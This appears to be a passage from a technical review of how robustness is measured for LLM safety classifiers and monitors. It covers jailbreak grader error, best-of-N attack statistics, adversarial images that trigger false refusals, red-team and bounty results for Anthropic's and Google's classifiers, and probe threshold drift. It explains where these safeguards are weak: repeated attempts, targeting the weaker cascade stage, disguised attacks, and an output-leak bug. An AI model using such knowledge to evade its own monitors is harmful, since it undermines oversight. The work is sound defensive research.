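Grader accuracy also depends on the model under attack. For plain requests, the grader from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, correctly judged 45% of answers from one model and 58% from another. Two models may therefore appear to differ in robustness because the grader handles one model's writing style better than the other's. Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether a grader gives the same verdict when run twice on the same answer.

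The choice of grader can matter even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared verdicts from the HarmBench grader and three small general-purpose language models with human labels on 596 answers. The last column below is calculated from the published error rates.

| Grader | Share of its flags that were right | Share of harmful answers it found | Attack success rate it would report |
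|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Larger models with carefully tuned instructions would probably do better than these three. Still, a researcher who used the smallest one would have reported a 3% success rate for attacks that succeeded 45% of the time. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found bias and noise at several stages of these evaluations, not only in grading. It also notes that researchers often do not report settings that can differ between studies, such as how the system splits text into tokens.

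### How false positives inflate a low success rate

If a share $p$ of attacks truly succeeds, the grader finds a share $r$ of the successes, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, then

$$\text{reported success rate} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

Take the best grader in Mu's comparison, with $f = 5.8\%$ and $r$ about 90%, and suppose an evaluator makes 10,000 attempts.

| True success rate | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
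|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 464 | 22.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 90 | 574 | 6.6% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 579 | 5.9% | 98% |

The grader is adequate for evaluating a weak defence but almost useless for evaluating a strong one. If a developer cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

Schwinn et al. and Yang Gao both recommend multiplying the reported attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of attacks it flags as successful that did succeed. This works only if the precision was measured in the same evaluation, because precision falls as successes become rarer. For example, the HarmBench grader's precision was 83.5% where 45% of attacks had succeeded. If the true success rate is 1% and the reported rate is 6.6%, multiplying by 83.5% gives 5.5%.

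Solving the formula for $p$ gives the right answer if $f$ is known exactly:

$$p = \frac{6.64\% - 5.8\%}{90\% - 5.8\%} = 1.0\%$$

But Mu's estimate of 5.8% comes from about 11 errors among 189 failed attacks, so the true value could easily be a percentage point or two higher or lower. If $f$ were 5%, the estimate of $p$ would nearly double to 1.9%, and if $f$ were 7%, it would be negative.

A better approach is to grade only the attempts that the safety classifier didn't block, since a blocked attempt has failed by definition. If the classifier blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 attempts and 100 of the other 500 succeed, the grader flags 90 answers correctly and 23 wrongly. The reported success rate is then 1.1%, and people can read all 113 flagged answers.

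They should also read a sample of the answers that the grader passed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two graders on the same set of answers. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe, and a human audit upheld 14% of those flags. The other flagged 0.3%, and the audit upheld 79%. The audit also found harm in 3% of the answers that both graders had passed (uncertainty range 1% to 9%). If the audited answers were a fair sample, the graders missed more harmful answers than they correctly flagged, even at the lower end of that range. Correcting only for false positives would then understate the success rate.

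### One attempt and a whole campaign

Someone whose request fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Papers' success rates can't be compared unless each paper says whether its rate is per attempt or per campaign.

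Putting the average success rate per attempt into the formula overestimates campaign success whenever some requests succeed more easily than others, because extra attempts add little for requests that were already easy. Suppose 2% of harmful requests succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of success on each request after 100 attempts, but the attacker succeeds on only 2% of requests.

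To allow for this variation, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the expected share of requests that still resist after $N$ attempts is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

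where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each factor in the product is the chance that the next attempt fails given that the previous $j$ all failed. The factors rise towards 1 because a request that has failed many times is probably a hard one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the first attempt succeeds 1% of the time. After 100 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only 0.09%.

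| Attempts per request | Success if every request has a 1% rate | Success if rates vary, with an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly an attack's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, and attacks with similar average success rates can have very different values of $\alpha$. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often when each had 15 attempts. Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can therefore misidentify the more dangerous one.

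Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues extrapolate from a smaller number $n$. If $S_n$ is the measured success rate after $n$ attempts, they predict

$$S_N \approx 1 - (1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With 100 attempts per request, they predicted success after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives the smaller error as 1.25.)

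Biroli disputes that the exponent $\alpha$ is constant. In his measurements on open models, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He uses a log-normal distribution of success rates, which contains fewer requests that are almost impossible, so the share that still resist falls faster when attempts are numerous. He fitted this distribution and the Beta distribution to data from up to 100 attempts, then predicted the share of requests that would still resist after up to 10,000. The log-normal predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta predictions by a factor of between 1.7 and 2. These tests covered only two small models and one set of 400 requests, but they are a reason to distrust long extrapolations from the Beta model.

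At large budgets, the hardest requests determine the result because the attacker has already succeeded on the others. Biroli found that the curve for a finite set eventually depends on its single hardest request. Even ten thousand attempts at each request can't make up for having a small set, such as 100 requests.

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, 1,000 attempts at a request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even if no attack ever works. This may explain one of the comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues, in which an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for the grader's precision.

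Both statistical models assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the models predict. An operator who suspends accounts after repeated violations limits the number of attempts. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request may find that request hard, but one who would accept any harmful answer can look for the easiest request. In the example where 2% of requests succeed half the time, an attacker who would accept any harmful answer only needs to find one request in that 2%.

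### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may want the system to refuse legitimate users. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, consider an attacker who alters harmless pictures and publishes them online. The system then refuses ordinary requests that include these pictures. In Biggio and Roli's terms, this is an attack on availability.

Shi and colleagues tested four safety classifiers that process images together with text. The attacker had each classifier's weights but did not know what users would write alongside the images. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, the classifiers flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% of the altered images. Halving that limit lowered the range only to 70.4% to 80.6%. The same classifiers flagged almost none of the unaltered images, but the researchers had selected images that one of the classifiers had rated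 safe, so this is not a normal false-alarm rate.

Gradient methods work poorly on text but are effective on images, because images can change by small amounts. A safety classifier that accepts pictures is therefore exposed to attacks that a text-only one largely avoids. Compressing or blurring the images before classification helped only a little, reducing the share flagged from 78% to between 61% and 71% in a test with the smaller budget.

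The changes were probably visible, although Shi and colleagues call them imperceptible. The average LPIPS was 0.21 for the smaller budget and 0.31 for the larger, whereas Yao and Juarez accepted an attack on their image verifier only if the LPIPS was below 0.05. Visible changes might not matter much in practice, since someone who downloads a slightly noisy picture has little reason to suspect an attack.

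The attack depended heavily on access to the weights. When Shi and colleagues tried images made for one classifier on the others, only 0.7% to 3.7% triggered a refusal, which they attribute to differences in how the classifiers process images. Keeping the weights private therefore gives real protection against this particular attack, but the researchers did not try to make it work across classifiers, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

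Even a few altered images can push a classifier past a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.1% of ordinary requests. If 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests contains an altered image, and the classifier refuses 80% of those, the overall false-alarm rate rises to 0.18%. Most of the additional false alarms affect users who share popular pictures.

A strict limit on false alarms makes this attack harder because it raises the threshold the altered images have to reach, but it also lets more harmful requests through. Shi and colleagues count only the classifiers' safe-or-unsafe decisions, so it remains unknown how much a stricter threshold would have protected the four classifiers they tested.

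## Thresholds and red-team results of deployed safety classifiers

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a text filter that would almost never let a harmful sentence through. The project used a safe substitute for a dangerous task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. A false accept was a continuation with an injury that the classifier let through.

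Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered continuations, and chose the lowest threshold at which the filtered text was still about as good. The thresholds for their four classifiers were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the filter rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury. On ordinary text, each classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences, or about 0.1%. With two misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 0.26%.

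The tradeoff was a false-alarm rate of about 25%. That rate is workable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a person whose legitimate question is blocked has no similar remedy.

Before adversarial training, contractors needed 20 minutes per successful attack on the classifier, or 13 with a tool that suggested changes. After training, they needed 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. The first and last classifiers each missed two sentences on ordinary text, so a test without attackers would have shown no difference between them.

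In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Redwood Research said that its first account had been too positive and that the classifier was not adversarially robust. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakably violent passage that scored 0.10%, below the strict final threshold. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the training attacks. Most of those attacks were borderline cases, and they had only needed to score below 5%, about 25 times the final threshold.

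### Constitutional Classifiers at two operating points

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate harmless and harmful requests and answers from this list. They varied these examples by translation, paraphrase and known attack methods, then trained one classifier for requests and another for answers.

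The answer classifier has to decide before it has seen the whole answer. For each token $t$, it learns to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. If $z_t$ is its raw output and $\sigma$ converts that output to a probability, the prediction used in training is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{i \le t} \sigma(z_i)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The maximum matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the network's parameters.

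Sharma and colleagues describe two main versions of the system:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Attackers | 183 active testers | Automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |

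A jailbreak is a way of getting past a language model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a subject. Testers of the prototype tried to get answers to ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that met this standard, despite an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best tester got answers to six questions, counting all of their reports together.

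The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38% refusal rate should not be combined, because they come from different versions of the system. The version that people tested was a prototype that refused 44% of its traffic, which makes blocking attacks much easier. The refusal rate also depends on the range of weapons covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved methods to the prototype's wider range, the system refused 1.74% of production traffic.

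The later version's thresholds, one for each classifier, were chosen by trying many pairs and keeping the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. The only strict limit was 0.5 percentage points of additional refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The other two were a rate of 5% on single WildChat questions and 5 percentage points of additional refusals on a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

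Anthropic's announcement of the system describes the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals as not statistically significant. That result is not very informative, because the sample contained only 5,000 conversations and the increase amounts to about 19 of them. If the classifiers had wrongly refused exactly 19 conversations, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 0.23% to 0.59%. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

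Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels until the last two days, when four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although an operator could have updated them once attacks appeared. These conditions favoured the attackers, but the demonstration still showed that a universal jailbreak was possible.

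### Why Anthropic counts universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise needs reliable answers to many questions to carry out a complex scientific process. To illustrate this, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their best tester got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If a process needs ten detailed answers and the chances are independent, an attacker would get all ten 0.6% of the time.

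The argument is weaker for an attacker who already knows part of the process. The hardest question was answered in only four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. Someone who can find the answers to the hard questions elsewhere doesn't need a universal jailbreak. Counting universal jailbreaks therefore measures protection against novices better than protection against people with some training.

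A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on difficult multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. A detailed answer obtained this way may well be wrong, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

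A programming error caused what at first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report on the prototype. The system sometimes delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had made the right decision, so testing only its scores would not have revealed the fault.

### Why a first stage can raise more false alarms

The first system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in the context of the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request but took about 50% more compute to run.

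To save money, they next built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. Only the second classifier can cause a refusal. If the first stage escalates a share $f_1$ of harmless exchanges, and the second stage flags a share $f_2$ of those, the false-alarm rate is $f_1 f_2$. For example, if the first stage escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

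The earlier example of a safety classifier shows how much this helps. Harmless exchanges score $N(0,1)$ and attacks score $N(3,1)$.

| Harmless exchanges flagged | Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks flagged after the attacker lowers the score by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 14% |
| 5.5% | 1.60 | 92% | 66% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 96% | 76% |

This classifier would catch fewer than half of attacks if it had to refuse exchanges on its own at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. When it is used as a first stage and escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges to the next stage, it also escalates 92% of attacks.

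If the second stage receives only 92% of attacks and catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 83% overall. The second stage alone would catch 90% if it did equally well on all traffic. A cascade in which only the second stage decides saves computing time, but it can't detect more attacks than that stage would if it ran on all traffic.

An attacker must fool both the verifier and the spoofing detector in voice verification, but only one stage of a cascade, and an informed attacker would probably choose the easier one. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing, but a new kind of attack might still pass.

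The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used $\frac{1}{3} + 0.1$, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so the next saving had to come from reducing its compute.

### The probe and the weighted score

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. A probe adds little computation because it uses activations that the language model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

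The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up, giving a raw output for each token. During training, the system averages these outputs over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. With $\bar z_t$ for the average at token $t$, the weight of that token in the training loss is

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{i} \exp(\bar z_i)}$$

Each label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. An unweighted loss would train the probe to raise its score during this harmless beginning. With these weights, a token scored $-3$ counts about 400 times less than one scored $+3$, so the probe can give the beginning a low score with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the loss on the highest scores, the ones that could cause a false alarm.

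The probe reads every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected model, writes its answer. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the raw outputs of both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is $2.2 - 0.9 = 1.3$. The system refuses if this exceeds its threshold. An attacker who lowers only the classifier's output by 2 lowers the final score by 0.9. The probe decides which exchanges the classifier reads, and it also has slightly more than half of the weight in the final score.

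Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps if they make different mistakes. In the running example, each detects 46% of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Averaging their scores raises detection to 53% if the scores have a correlation of 0.8, and to 65% if the correlation is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. However, they measured this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and an attacker who optimises against both the probe and the classifier could make them fail together.

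In the recorded exchanges, only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The testers who produced those attacks were working against other systems, so this measures how well old attacks transfer to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combinations of classifiers on the same test data, which makes those results look slightly too good. The effect is probably small for the combination of probe and classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

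### From WildChat to production traffic

To compare systems fairly, Cunningham and colleagues limited refusals on WildChat to 0.1% for the older pair, the exchange classifier, and the second stage of the first cascade. The cascade refuses only what its second stage flags, so it also refuses at most 0.1% of WildChat.

Refusal rates were lower on production traffic. The older pair refused 0.073% of queries, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the first cascade 0.036% and the final system 0.050%. This comparison used a newer version of the older pair than the one that produced the 0.38% figure.

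Two systems with the same refusal rate on WildChat can therefore have refusal rates in production that differ by a factor of two. The traffic may also have differed, since the systems guarded different models at different times. The first cascade refused half as much traffic as the older pair and still had fewer serious vulnerabilities per query, so its improvement did not come from a more aggressive threshold. The final system refused 39% more traffic than the first cascade, which may account for some of its lower vulnerability rate.

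These rates count every refusal, including correct ones. If the final system correctly refused one query in 10,000, a fifth of its refusals would be correct and its false-alarm rate would be about 0.04%. Unless people read the refused conversations, the production refusal rate gives only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and one

Testers attacked all four systems through a bounty programme that paid up to $25,000 or $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that drew out answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries, excluding users whom the classifiers had refused 5% of the time or less, because those users might not have been testing the system.

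| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The ranges in the last column all overlap. They come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. That probability rises to 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the oldest system's rate, which is based on only 13 cases. Finding a single vulnerability in the final system is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust than the oldest one. Finding only one in 254,000 queries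 would have ruled out the oldest system's measured rate with 95% confidence.

The evidence is better for exchange classification in general, which all three newer systems use. Together, those systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the newer three would account for eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time.

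But these calculations assume that queries are independent, which they aren't. A tester may send thousands of variations on one idea, and an idea that works may lead to several vulnerabilities. If each successful idea produced three vulnerabilities, then at the oldest system's rate, testers of the final system would have had 1.2 successful ideas on average, and a 29% chance of having none. The ranges in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

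The testing conditions also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, showed testers sample questions with their scoring guides, paid more for universal attacks, and stopped requiring credits for queries. Sample questions and higher rewards should make testers more effective, but free queries may encourage them to send more queries that are unlikely to succeed, which would lower the rate per query even if the classifier had not improved.

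Hours of work are a more useful measure of an attacker's effort, but they are also uncertain. The one tester who succeeded against the final system reported 30 hours, while all testers together spent about 1,736. Attackers can't know in advance that they will be the one who succeeds, so a typical tester should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours than 30. With only one success, the average per success could plausibly be from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

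No bounty participant found a single attack that answered all of the programme's questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore can't rule out better attacks by people who did not take part. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the British and American government institutes for AI security for testing versions of the system, but do not report their results.

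### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The difficulty is that such requests resemble legitimate security work, and some include hundreds of thousands of words of computer code. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash using only 3,175 examples, almost all short, then tested them on longer inputs, multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks. The probes are applied only to the user's side of an exchange, whereas Anthropic's is also applied to the answer.

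Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of errors on validation data, rather than fixing a false-alarm rate. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50 and missed attacks had a weight of 5, so lowering the threshold was worthwhile if it caught more than ten additional percentage points of attacks for each additional point of false alarms.

In the running example, this rule would set the threshold at 2.27, where the false-alarm rate is 1.2% and the classifier detects 77% of attacks. To lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the rule would have to weight false alarms about 118 times as heavily as missed attacks, instead of ten times. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests. This is seven times the rate that Anthropic used on WildChat, so the two companies' detection rates aren't comparable.

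The validation data contained only short inputs, and some thresholds failed badly on long ones:

| Classifier | Short ordinary requests flagged | Long ordinary requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% | 48% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 1.12% | 82% | 0% | 39% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% | 42% |
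| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% | 21% |

Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens in an input of 900,000 each score 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only about 0.001. Using the highest token score instead causes more false positives on long inputs, which have more chances to produce an unusually high score. If a harmless input of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would almost certainly cross it, assuming each 1,000-token stretch is independent.

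The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and using the highest of these averages. For one of its components, with $v_j$ for the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ for the importance that the probe gives it, the result is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The harmful passage then only has to stand out within its own ten tokens, and one unusual token has less effect. Training a different probe on long inputs also worked but required 22 times the resources.

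All four classifiers in the table missed more of the disguised attacks than of the plain short ones. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks and 9% of the plain ones. Kramár and colleagues call the test with disguised attacks adaptive, but in its final form a language model disguised each attack in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. A more elaborate procedure that did use feedback was not significantly better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The 42% miss rate is best read as a minimum for an informed attacker.

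Google's cascade also works differently from Anthropic's. It accepts requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. When it sent fewer, it still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. This is possible because the probe sometimes corrects the language model's mistakes. However, the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best point from results on the test data, so the advantage may be smaller than reported.

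A probe that can flag requests on its own also needs a stricter upper threshold. If it flags 0.5% of harmless requests on its own, the system's false-alarm rate is at least 0.5%, regardless of the second stage. Anthropic's probe doesn't impose this minimum because the second classifier contributes to every refusal.

### What the testers knew

Few of these tests involved an informed attacker. The table lists what each group had to work with.

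| Test | The attackers' access |
|---|---|
| Redwood's contractors | The classifier's score, with suggestions calculated from the models and their gradients |
| Anthropic's prototype | A description of the system, and one retry after learning which answers had counted |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | Queries and an automatic grader |
| Anthropic's later bounty programme | Queries, plus sample questions and scoring guides for the two cascades |
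| Google's disguised attacks | A language model that made one attempt at each attack, without feedback |

Anthropic's testers did not have the weights of the language model or its classifiers. They could learn from refusals, but they couldn't see how close an exchange had come to the threshold or calculate which change would lower its score. The results are relevant to attackers who use the public service, but are much weaker evidence of how the system would hold up if its weights leaked.

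Redwood's experiment is the only one of these that measured how much greater access helps attackers. The tool reduced the time per successful attack by 35% before adversarial training and by 41% afterwards. This effect is small compared with that of white-box attacks on voice verifiers, and is consistent with the finding that gradients are a poor guide to changes in text. But the contractors without the tool could still see the classifier's score, which Anthropic's testers could not, so the figures exclude any advantage from seeing the score. Redwood also expected the tool to save proportionally more time on flagrant failures than on the borderline ones its contractors mostly found.

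## How a threshold drifts after deployment and how attackers can move it

Developers set a threshold using data collected before deployment. Afterward, users change their habits and developers update the language model whose activations a probe reads. Either change can shift the scores of ordinary inputs while the threshold stays the same.

In the running example of a safety classifier, harmless exchanges score $N(0,1)$, attacks score $N(3,1)$, and a threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to every score. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 98%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.48%. If the update instead increases the standard deviation of the harmless scores by 20%, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.50% and the AUC falls by only one percentage point.

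| False-alarm rate before | After adding 0.5 to every score | After a 20% wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% (2.5 times) | 8.5% (1.7 times) |
| 1% | 3.4% (3.4 times) | 2.6% (2.6 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.48% (4.8 times) | 0.50% (5.0 times) |
| 0.01% | 0.064% (6.4 times) | 0.097% (9.7 times) |

A stricter limit suffers a larger relative change because the normal curve falls away faster further from its centre.

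A downward shift in scores is harder to notice because no user would complain about fewer false alarms. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.017%, but it would also cut detection from 46% to 28%.

### Frozen probes after a model update

Shire and Kim measured this kind of drift on real models. They trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate, and then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two data sets, for 18 cases in total. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the cases.

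| Update | Change in false alarms, 1% threshold | Change in false alarms, 5% threshold | Detection at the 1% threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17 times | 5.2 times | 40% to 79% | 91.7% to 91.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 times | 3.0 times | 41% to 68% | 92.0% to 92.1% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 42% to 57% | 91.6% to 91.6% |
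| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 37% to 43% | 90.9% to 91.3% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 0.11 times | 74% to 37% | 97.8% to 97.3% |

In all 11 cases where the rate doubled or halved, it changed by a larger factor at the 1% threshold than at the 5% threshold. Shire and Kim did not test a 0.1% threshold. If the scores in the first row were Gaussian, the results at 1% and 5% would imply that a threshold set for 0.1% would flag about 7% of harmless prompts after the update.

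The extra false alarms can disproportionately affect users whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. After the same Mistral update, a probe on a middle layer flagged 48% of a set of such prompts, up from 5%.

It is unclear how often such drift happens in practice. The rate doubled in eight of the first nine cases but only two of the other nine. Most of the first nine turned a base model into a chat model, and the researchers had no written rule for choosing them. The others were mostly updates to models that already had some chat training, which is closer to what an operator would do. The two groups also differed in how the models processed the prompts, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

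Shire and Kim then fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. Averaged over the model's layers, the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of 1.6 after 25 training steps on general instructions, and by a factor of about 10 after 25 steps on safety data. Each figure comes from a single training run, but they suggest that fine-tuning on safety data can change a probe's false-alarm rate more than fine-tuning on general instructions does.

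Of the 107 predictions the researchers had registered in their own repository, 69 held. The drift was largest after the fewest fine-tuning steps, although they had expected it to grow with more. Mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones was never worse than no repair in the seven updates they checked, although they had expected it often would be. At least 16 of the 24 predictions they recorded as failed had overestimated an effect.

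### Finding and repairing the drift

A published check raises an alarm when the AUC falls by 0.05 or drops below 0.70, but it raised none in the 18 cases. An operator can do much better by keeping the harmless calibration prompts and rescoring them with the updated model. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer, counting a combination as damaged if its false-alarm rate had doubled or halved.

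| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC | 2% | 100% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and spread of their scores | 92% | 90% |
| General test for any change in their scores | 97% | 54% |

The third check assumes a normal distribution. In a separate set of 63 combinations, the changes in mean and spread accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. Among the combinations where the rate had moved noticeably, they did so in only 77%, and the change in mean alone did so in 41%. The assumption is riskier at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

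A stricter limit on the false-positive rate requires a larger stored set of harmless prompts to detect drift by counting flags. To detect a rise in that rate from 0.1% to 0.48%, an operator could score 2,000 harmless prompts and raise an alarm if six or more are flagged. This test would catch the rise 92% of the time and would raise an alarm 1.7% of the time when the rate had not changed.

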